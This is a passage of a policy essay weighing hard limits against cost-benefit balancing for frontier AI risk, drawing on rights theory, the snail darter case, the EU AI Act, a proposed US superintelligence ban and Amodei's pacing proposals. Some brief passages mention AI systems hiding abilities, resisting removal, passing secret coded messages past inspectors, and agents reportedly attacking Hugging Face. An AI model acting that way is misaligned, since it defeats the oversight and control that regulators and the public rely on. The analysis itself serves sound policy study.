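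In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever good would come of it. He considers letting people cross those limits if they pay full compensation afterwards, but then everybody would live in fear, including people who are never harmed and so never compensated. A society may therefore forbid some activities as too risky. It owes compensation to people whom the ban seriously disadvantages in ordinary life, such as an epileptic who may no longer drive. Nozick excludes bans on forcing Russian roulette on others and on unusually dangerous manufacturing processes, so an AI company that had to stop would presumably get no compensation.

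T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known example of one person's claim not being outweighed by other people's gains. Equipment has fallen on a technician in a television station's transmitter room, crushing a hand and causing agonising shocks. Rescuing the technician immediately would mean switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. If enough people were watching, balancing would favour waiting, since their small annoyances would add up to more than the technician's agony. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should go in at once, because each viewer has only a small complaint and nobody experiences the total.

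The law professor Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, applies similar reasoning to safety law. After a minor injury, a court can restore fairness by making whoever caused it pay compensation. Compensation can't undo a death, so whoever creates a risk of death has to treat people fairly at the time. Keating thinks it is unfair to weigh such a harm against benefits that matter little to the people who receive them. On this view, the law may demand more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would justify. It may require companies to remove every significant risk of physical harm, or at least to meet a feasibility standard.

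Economists reply that such precautions waste money. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell objected that Keating's approach "clearly would make everyone worse off". That may be true on the roads, where nearly everybody both creates the danger and bears it, but it doesn't follow where one group pays for precautions that protect another. Keating is also unpersuaded by the argument that the money could save more lives elsewhere. One statistician suggested that a rational government would set up computer dating services before it regulated nuclear power, because staying single shortens a man's life by 3,500 days and smoking by only 2,250. The comparison fails because a reactor's owner has a duty to keep the neighbours safe, and nobody has a duty to find other people a spouse.

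### Driving, flying and other ordinary risks

An absolute right against any risk of death would forbid nearly everything people do, including driving and flying. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a ten-mile trip to a restaurant has about a 1 in 8 million chance of ending in one, and the pedestrians along the way haven't consented to that risk. Flying also endangers people on the ground, because aircraft occasionally crash into houses.

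Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can prevent it only by shooting the skier. An absolutist says that the bystander may shoot a skier who means to kill but never an innocent one, and the bystander can't be sure whether this skier is innocent. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the bystander can never act. So the absolutist needs a cut-off, a probability of innocence low enough to ignore. But suppose there are two skiers, each threatening a different group. The probability of innocence may be below the cut-off for each skier, while the probability that at least one of them is innocent is above it. It would then be permissible to shoot either skier but wrong to shoot both.

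AI model releases that each meet a risk limit can together exceed it. Under a limit of 1 in 5,000, a regulator would approve a release with a 1 in 6,000 chance of disaster, and then another. Together, the two carry a chance of about 1 in 3,000, and 200 such releases carry a chance of about 3.3%. The regulator could limit the total risk for the whole industry, but then a company's right to release a model would depend on how much risk its rivals had already used up.

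Nozick saw no principled way for a theory of rights to set the cut-off. Existing cut-offs for individual risk also give odd results for large disasters. In the invented release decision, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths gives each of the world's 8 billion people a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying. That is barely above the 1 in a million that Britain's HSE treats as negligible, although the expected toll is 10,000 people. Even a risk of extinction can fall below HSE's ceiling for members of the public. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 1 in 20,000 a year for each person, half the ceiling. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which exceeds it.

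The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replaces the cut-off with a test of fairness. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override this right if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving meets this test for most people, since even those who never drive rely on ambulances and delivery vans.

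Whether the invented release passes Hansson's test depends on who gets the $500 billion. Shared equally, it would give everyone on Earth $62.50, against a risk valued at $12.50 each if a life is worth $10 million. If only Americans shared it, each would gain about $1,470, and the other 96% of humanity would bear the same risk without any of the benefit. Cost-benefit balancing gives the same total in both cases. The release would fail Hansson's test in the second case, and probably should, but the company could remedy this by sharing the benefits more widely. The test is less helpful when the benefit is real but small, as $62.50 is compared with a death.

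Another reply to the problem of ordinary risks is that people consent to them through the legislators they elect, who allow cars, reactors and AI. This works fairly well for a reactor whose neighbours can vote, but most of the people whom an American model might kill can't vote in American elections. A strict defender of rights would add that a right gives people little protection if a majority can vote it away.

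Yet requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto, and people dying of diseases that AI might cure could object to that veto. Keating's *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* gives the usual answer, that avoiding harm has priority over providing benefits. On this view, a company whose model kills people has harmed them, while a regulator who delays a cure has only failed to help. Much of the disagreement between balancing and rights is over this distinction. It seems right that a company may not kill one person to cure two others, but it is harder to accept that a regulator has only failed to help when it is actively preventing someone from selling the cure.

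Many philosophers therefore hold that rights are strong but yield when enough is at stake. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". A theory with such a threshold can still differ from balancing, because the kind of benefit matters as well as the amount. At $10 million a life, cost-benefit analysis counts $500 billion in benefits the same as 50,000 lives saved. If the model's benefits are cheaper software and better entertainment, a defender of rights can deny that they ever justify deaths, however large the sum. If the model would save 50,000 patients, the defender has to take the trade seriously. With frontier AI, both sides can claim that the stakes exceed the threshold, so the theory doesn't settle the dispute.

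### When one risk falls on everybody

In these examples, the people who gain are mostly not the people who suffer. But if AI kills everyone, the people who hoped to profit die too. Scanlon's example illustrates the wrong of sacrificing one group for another, and nobody has done that here.

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) judges a policy by whether it can be justified to each person in advance, given that person's prospects. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. One saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the riskier vaccine, but it gives every child better prospects, so Frick thinks the doctors can justify it to each of them.

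On this view, a gamble with everyone's life may be permissible if each person expects to gain, much as in Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery. But Bostrom's basic calculation uses an average. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, the 33% ceiling would hold only for someone with 40 years left. Someone with 10 years left would gain from the gamble at any risk below 67%, but a child with 70 years left would gain only below 22%. If the gamble has to be justifiable to everyone, the ceiling can be no higher than the child's 22%. For a person who would get no access to the new medicine, or doesn't want it, the ceiling is zero.

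People may not have accepted a risk even if it is likely to benefit them. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. There is little evidence on whether people would accept the risks of superhuman AI, but what exists doesn't suggest that they would. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, 64% of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

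Theories of rights have trouble giving a claim to future people, who can't consent to the risk and whom extinction would prevent from living. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) that on Scanlon's theory people who never exist have no complaint, so the wrong lies in what extinction does to the living. Frick, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), also denies that merely possible people have claims, and rests the case against extinction on the value of humanity itself. A disaster with survivors is different, because their descendants would inherit the damage and could resent it. Lack of consent is therefore a firmer basis for a rights argument against gambling with everyone's life than the claims of people who would never exist. It justifies requiring that people be asked first, which is weaker than a permanent ban.

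### The snail darter and the exemption committee

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 is a famous American attempt to put a claim beyond balancing, though it protects animals and plants rather than people. It forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. That same year, a biologist found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in a stretch of river the Tennessee Valley Authority was preparing to flood. By 1978 the Tellico Dam was almost complete and had cost more than $100 million. The US Supreme Court nonetheless stopped the dam by six votes to three in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*, finding that Congress had meant to halt extinctions "whatever the cost".

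Within months, Congress loosened the rule by setting up a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad. The committee can exempt a project if at least five of its seven members agree that no reasonable alternative exists and that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of saving the species another way. In January 1979 it unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economist, pointed out that the dam's benefits wouldn't cover even the cost of finishing it. The dam had therefore failed both the absolute rule and the cost-benefit test. Congress then exempted it in a spending bill, and the reservoir filled.

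The committee granted only two exemptions in its first 45 years. One was for a dam in Wyoming, with conditions to protect whooping cranes. The other, in 1992, covered 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in the forests of the northern spotted owl, and the government later abandoned those sales. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least four times a year. A commentary published by the news site Deceleration lists the committee's revival among the changes that could undo decades of recovery.

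The law professor Sinden (2005) argues in *In Defense of Absolutes* that an absolute rule can serve its purpose even with an exemption committee, because its purpose is to strengthen the weaker side in bargaining. Many people care a little about a species, while a few companies stand to lose a lot of money by protecting it. The companies usually win when officials weigh costs and benefits, because those calculations are easy to manipulate. An absolute rule lets the weaker side credibly threaten to stop a project in court. The two sides then bargain, and they seldom settle on absolute protection.

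The record fits this account. Ya-Wei Li and Jacob Malcom found in 2015 that the Fish and Wildlife Service had reviewed more than 88,000 federal actions under the Act since 2008 without stopping or extensively altering any of them for jeopardising a species. Developers presumably changed many plans in advance, but the count can't show how many, or whether the changes were worth their cost.

Potential victims of an AI catastrophe are an even weaker interest than the friends of a fish, because nobody knows who they are, while AI companies can telephone the White House. That makes Sinden's argument one of the better reasons for an AI prohibition. But the threat works only if somebody has the right to sue and a judge can tell whether the defendant has crossed the line. The opponents of Tellico could point to a particular fish. (Even that was less definite than it seemed. In 2025 a team of biologists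 concluded that the snail darter had never been a separate species.)

### Banned uses and red lines for AI

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has been in application since February 2025. As adopted, it lists eight banned practices, including these:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet
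- inferring employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons
- manipulating people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A scraped database is easy to define, and an inspector with access to the company can find it. Manipulation is much harder to prove, because someone has to show that a technique changed a person's behaviour and that the change did serious harm. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has exceptions for finding missing people, preventing attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. Officers who use these exceptions must show that each use is necessary and proportionate, so applying the ban still involves balancing. The eight banned practices do not include building or releasing a dangerously capable model.

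The campaign for red lines targets those dangers. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, a group of organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. Governments had not done so by early December. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* separates bans on what people do with AI from bans on what AI systems do by themselves, and proposes that a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. It concedes that some of its own examples don't meet these criteria. Whether a model has given effective advice on weapons, for example, depends on what the user already knows and intends.

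In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met privately in London to discuss possible red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the ideas that drew notable support, though not full consensus. The table applies the tests of definition and detection to five of these ideas.

| Proposed red line | Can a law define it? | Can an inspector detect it? |
|---|---|---|
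| AI that can launch nuclear weapons by itself | Yes | Hardly, since states hide these systems and a human may merely rubber-stamp the decision |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Partly, since much of the knowledge also has peaceful uses | Often, by testing the model and checking its logs |
| Models that update their own weights while in use | Yes | Yes, with access to the company's servers |
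| Secret coded messages between AI systems | Yes | With difficulty, since the systems would be hiding them |
| AI that improves AI | Not without an arbitrary line, since it has already begun | Partly, from a company's internal records |

Only the ban on models that update their own weights does well on both tests, but it could block some harmless products that learn from their users. A regulator can make the ban on help with weapons more workable by turning it into a list of test questions that a model must refuse, and the London participants suggested building on existing weapons treaties. The list would not match the danger exactly, but a company could comply with it and an outsider could check that it had. Participants warned that without such verification, red lines could be purely symbolic. They also expected governments to claim exemptions for national security.

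### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers included the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A draft bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes both conditions for lifting the ban.

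The first condition puts the burden of proof on developers, and the second is a version of the consent that the rights argument requires. The statement doesn't specify who would measure either. Forecasters who debated AI risk for months barely changed one another's minds, so a consensus might never form, and the ban would then become permanent without anyone having chosen that. Public support is easier to measure, at least within one country. Even people who want to build superintelligence may accept part of the idea, as OpenAI's leaders did when they wrote that they would rather never build it than surrender human control.

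Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill in September 2026. Which systems it would ban depends heavily on the wording of its definition. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and leading models arguably did that already. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill as introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The 2025 statement had described something much stronger, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

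The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's most contested part also bans "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one. Two of them are the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that existing models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into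 computers. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use, and adds that its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

The objection is a sound reading of those words. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists further traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, and any current chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. A ban on possession could also apply to people who have only downloaded a model's weights. Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

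Still, the sponsors had a reason to make the ban broad. A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, because testers could confirm that a system was superintelligent only after somebody had built it, and such a system might be able to hide its abilities or resist removal. A useful ban therefore has to cover traits that appear earlier in development, but the earlier a trait appears, the more likely it is that harmless or valuable systems share it. The snail darter's defenders didn't face this problem, because the fish they wanted to protect was already a distinct endangered species.

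Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The existing bill uses that term once, without defining it. A narrower law could forbid a specific step, such as starting a large training run that no person has reviewed. An inspector inside the company could check the records for a reviewer's name, but could not tell whether the reviewer had understood what the AI proposed.

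## Combining a hard limit with balancing

A regulator can ban one step, such as a training run that no person has reviewed, and use cost-benefit balancing for everything short of it. It can also first rule out every option that exceeds a limit, then choose the best of those that remain. The British bands for industrial risk work roughly this way.

### Limit first, then balance

Suppose the company in the hypothetical release decision finds further safeguards that would cost another $60 billion. Together with the delay, they would cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 5,000.

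| Option | Chance of 10 million deaths | Cost of safeguards and delay | Expected loss | Net expected value | Within a limit of 1 in 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 1 in 1,000 | none | $100 billion | $400 billion | No |
| Delay, then release | 1 in 2,000 | $30 billion | $50 billion | $420 billion | No |
| Delay and add the safeguards | 1 in 5,000 | $90 billion | $20 billion | $390 billion | Yes |
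| Refuse | none | none | none | $0 | Yes |

A regulator who only balances orders the delay and skips the extra safeguards. A regulator who applies the limit first has two options left, and balancing then favours release with the safeguards. The limit costs society $30 billion of expected value in this example. The regulator should keep balancing once the risk is below the limit. If spending another $5 billion would halve the remaining risk, the regulator should require it, because it would save 1,000 expected lives at $5 million each. If the same reduction cost $15 billion, the regulator should not require it, because each expected life saved would cost $15 million.

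The hard limit can also apply to costs. In Gan's study of computing power, the regulator caps the services that customers may lose and limits the delay to any new ability to 12 months, then minimizes the chance of catastrophe within both caps. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* combines a deadline with a ceiling on danger and examines when a regulator can guarantee both, since two hard limits may conflict. Its ceiling is close to one that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave as an example: a 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay there. Even a hard limit like this can still be very loose. If three companies each stayed at exactly 1% for 18 months, their combined risk of catastrophe would be 42%.

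### The price hidden in a limit

Economists often object that every limit implicitly puts a price on a life. Cutting the risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 lowers expected deaths from 5,000 to 2,000. If saving those 3,000 lives costs $60 billion, the limit implies a price of $20 million per life, twice the $10 million used elsewhere in the example.

The price per life saved also varies widely from case to case, which a critic can fairly call inconsistent. If the safeguards had cost $6 billion, the price would have been $2 million a life, and balancing would have required them anyway. If the safeguards had not existed, the regulator would have refused the release, and society would have given up $470 billion to avoid 5,000 expected deaths, or $94 million per death.

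The arithmetic is right, and regulators should publish it, but it doesn't refute limits, partly because the cost per life saved is only as reliable as the risk estimate used to calculate it. The same safeguards save 60,000 expected lives at $1 million each if the pessimistic experts are right that the original risk was 1 in 50, but 300 at $200 million each if the optimists are right that it was 1 in 10,000.

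A price worked out afterwards also doesn't show why the regulator chose the limit. Someone who keeps a promise at a cost of $1,000 has not agreed to break it if the cost rises to $1,001. The regulator may have chosen the limit to protect a right, because it distrusts the estimates, or because companies need a rule they can plan around, and each of these reasons needs its own defence. The price is most useful as a warning that a limit has become extravagant. A regulator that gave catastrophe twice its usual weight would accept $20 million a life, which is hardly absurd, but $94 million is much harder to defend.

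A regulator could also set a limit and let companies pay a fixed price to exceed it. *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (1997) found that a strict target for carbon emissions did much better when polluters could pay a trigger price of $100 a ton instead of cutting further. One ton of carbon does about as much harm as the next, so the payment can fund an equal cut elsewhere. The idea transfers poorly to catastrophes because no payment can reverse 10 million deaths.

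### When a limit beats a price

If a limit implies a price, the government could simply charge the price, through a tax or through liability for harm. In 1974 Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when that is better. With full knowledge of companies' costs, a regulator would get the same result either way. Without it, a charge fixes what companies pay and lets the amount of safety vary, while a limit fixes the amount of safety and lets the cost vary. To a close approximation:

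advantage of a charge over a limit = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of a little more safety, c is how fast that cost rises as companies add safety, and b is how fast the benefit of a little more safety falls. A large b means that damage grows steeply as safety falls short. The limit is better when b is larger than c. Greater uncertainty about costs makes the difference between the two options larger but doesn't change which is better.

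Suppose a regulator wants companies to test each model for a set number of weeks. It expects the last week to cost $1 billion, but the true cost is typically $300 million higher or lower. The regulator can require the full period or charge $1 billion for each week a company skips.

| Each further week costs this much more | Each further week is worth this much less | Better rule | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
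| $100 million | $20 million | Charge | $360 million |
| $100 million | $400 million | Limit | $1.35 billion |
| $50 million | $400 million | Limit | $6.3 billion |

In the second row, a company whose costs are $300 million higher than expected pays the charge and skips three weeks of testing. In the third row it skips six weeks, because when the cost curve is flat, a small error in the charge causes a large shortfall in testing. Weitzman's own example is an emergency airlift. Since having too few planes would be a disaster while having too many would only be wasteful, a government should order the planes it needs instead of offering a price and hoping that enough turn up.

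Two other points in the paper favour limits on frontier AI. Charges work best with many independent producers, because those that can reduce harm most cheaply then make most of the reductions. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they use similar technology. A charge also needs continuous measurement, while a limit may need only a pass-or-fail check. For example, nobody can meter the pollution that seeps from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. An inspector could similarly check whether an AI company has put the required safeguards in place.

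It is less clear whether the damage is steep. In the invented release decision, every cut of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of disaster saves 1,000 expected lives, wherever the cut starts, so b is zero and the formula favours a charge. Damage can rise steeply only with the factors that raise the probability. For example, people may be able to contain a model easily up to some level of ability and hardly at all beyond it. Weitzman's result therefore supports limits on abilities, speed or safeguards near such a threshold, but gives little support to a limit on the probability itself. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but Weitzman thought that planners unsure of the curves would often prefer limits, because a badly chosen charge can go disastrously wrong in more situations.

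Weitzman (2019) showed that the same test applies to each government's choice when several regulate a shared pollutant. But each government uses the test on its own benefits, so one that ignores deaths abroad may choose a charge when a limit would be better for the world.

### Taxes, liability and insurance

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax can use existing tax systems and apply to measurable activities without requiring a definition of AI. But a tax on activities such as sales or computing power gives a company no reason to make a particular model safer.

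Liability follows the harm more closely, but it fails when the harm is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies deciding whether to deploy very powerful AI first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so it doesn't affect either company's choice between going first and going second. Damages due after extinction don't affect that choice either, because nobody would be left to pay or collect them, but money posted beforehand does. If deployment costs $100 billion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the second company gets a fifth of the prize, going first is more profitable once the prize exceeds $185 billion. If the first company must also post $500 billion that it loses when the system proves unsafe, the prize must exceed $278 billion.

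Compulsory insurance would put an insurer's money at stake. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers requiring frontier developers to carry around $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers suggested that a few large firms might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6% to 10% of the sum insured. Even $2 billion would cover only 0.002% of the loss in the invented disaster. The requirement would amount to a ban if nobody sold the cover, and would change little if developers could insure themselves.

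### Fixing the rule before the pressure starts

A company with a finished model will lobby hardest in the week of the decision. In the invented case, a balancing regulator drops the delay if the company persuades it that the chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, so winning that argument is worth $30 billion to the company. A legislature that sets a limit years earlier, before anyone knows which model it will stop, faces less of this pressure. Weitzman similarly wrote in a footnote that an agency that sets prices can adjust them more easily than a legislature can change limits, but is in more danger of "caving in to special interest groups".

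This argument favours some limits more than others. A limit of 1 in 5,000 still depends on an estimate, which the company can lobby over. The company has much less to argue about when the limit is a date or a test score.

A rule fixed early may also turn out wrong. Gan's study of computing power suggests that such a mistake need not do much harm. A regulator who had to commit to constant shares of computing power before learning how well safety research works did nearly as well as one who already knew, unless the safety research also made the models more capable. Gan acknowledges that legitimate safety research can have this effect.

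To work as a commitment, a rule must also be hard to undo. Congress exempted the Tellico Dam within two years of a court ruling against it, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause.

### Limits that bind one company or one country

A limit on one company may let a less careful one take the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between companies that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

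| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no cap on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row maximises the three companies' joint profits and gives no weight to anyone else's losses. Each company goes faster on its own because it counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, but gets the full benefit of arriving early and a better chance of dominating the market. A racing company would accept another month's delay only if that month removed 33 times as much danger as the three would require if they acted together. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. A pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain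 by speeding up again.

On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord would not slow the race, but it could still help. If every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, even though the companies would then race faster.

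Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario and set the strength of the competition to match them, so neither figure is a result of the model. The 69-month rule also leaves only 0.06% of computing power for making models more capable, which is effectively a pause. The model explains why a common rule achieves more than one company's restraint, but a regulator can't use it to decide how long a slowdown should last.

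Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find more room for voluntary restraint. In their model of two companies, safety improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's AI outpaces safety. Both companies race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses because a disaster would end its profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can last, and a legal limit might work mainly by assuring each company that the other will comply. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built, which is a reason for inspection even without a legal limit.

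Companies that are behind may need the most monitoring. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

The same worry, applied to rival countries, has become an argument against regulating at all. Vice President J.D. Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and AI companies warned that China would overtake the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives three replies. First, technological leads disappear quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models, for example, fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Second, well-designed rules often help innovation. Third, unregulated AI gives adversaries better tools for propaganda and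 biological weapons.

The first reply supports both sides, since a lead of a few months is hardly worth sacrificing safety for but is also easy to lose through delay. The second relies heavily on environmental rules, which changed what carmakers built without stopping them from building. A limit on AI development might stop AI companies from building. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer a better answer in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that slowing American companies slows Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and steal American methods. Nobody has measured by how much. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. That leaves room for a delay of several months, but the extra 51 months of Gan's common rule would require an agreement with China.

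### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower AI development without a halt, because AI had been speeding up its own improvement since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with China. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

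*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out five principles for a federal law, and together they combine a hard limit with balancing.

| Principle | Fixed duty or limit | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally | How much risk is acceptable |
| Testing and auditing | Government or licensed testers examine the model | Whether its risk is "unacceptable", in which case the government may block it |
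| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the access of an employee | Whether the company's safeguards are adequate |
| Waiting period | For 60 to 90 days, nobody may use a much stronger model to improve future ones | Which models count, and whether an agency should lengthen the wait |
| Pacing | Models past certain capability thresholds stay blocked without matching gains in safety | Where the thresholds lie and what counts as matching |

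The first three principles mostly require producing information, and the power to block a model lends itself to balancing. Only the waiting period is a numerical limit. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential Anthropic draft also set thresholds for blocking. Under the draft, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. But these thresholds don't specify how likely the harm must be.

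Amodei would also keep liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Keeping both is sensible because liability works best on harms a company can afford to pay for, and the law can address larger ones.

### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, but a much shorter one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate what each version would achieve.

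| | Anthropic's own wait | Proposed legal wait |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Status | An experiment by one company | Binding on all frontier companies |
| Delay before AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Safety and security work is exempt from Anthropic's wait. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". Lifland estimates that the postponement pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues.

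In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14-day wait. If six more generations of models lead to AI that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. Over the same six generations, the legal version would add 12 to 18 months. Both figures probably overstate the gain, since a company can keep doing research with its previous model while it waits. Häggström objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay as long as it can, whatever its rivals do.

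The competition argument answers part of this. One company's restraint achieves less than a common rule, so Anthropic has good reason to ask for a law. But that argument doesn't explain why the company can accept 14 days but not 30. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not see the measures as a serious sacrifice.

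Other critics distrust Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that bank supervision works because the government requires it and supervisors can impose heavy fines. Karpf adds that evaluators who work alongside far better-paid Anthropic staff might end up applying for jobs there. The November essay answers the first point by asking for a legal requirement, but it does not answer the second. The investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. In Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes an unfriendly response to his proposals outside the company.

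Lifland supports the first three principles and the waiting period, but wants a longer wait and would rather cap the computing power used for AI research than tie thresholds to evidence of safety. A cap is easier to check. A wait is also easier to check, because an evaluator can compare the day training ended with the day researchers first used the model. A company could still avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, so that no new model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates generously assume that every small improvement triggers the wait.

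Even then, the legal wait falls well short of what Amodei says is needed. He argued in the September essay that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger, but Lifland's highest estimate for the wait is about five months. Most of the remaining time would have to come from the pacing thresholds, which depend more on judgement than any other part of the plan.
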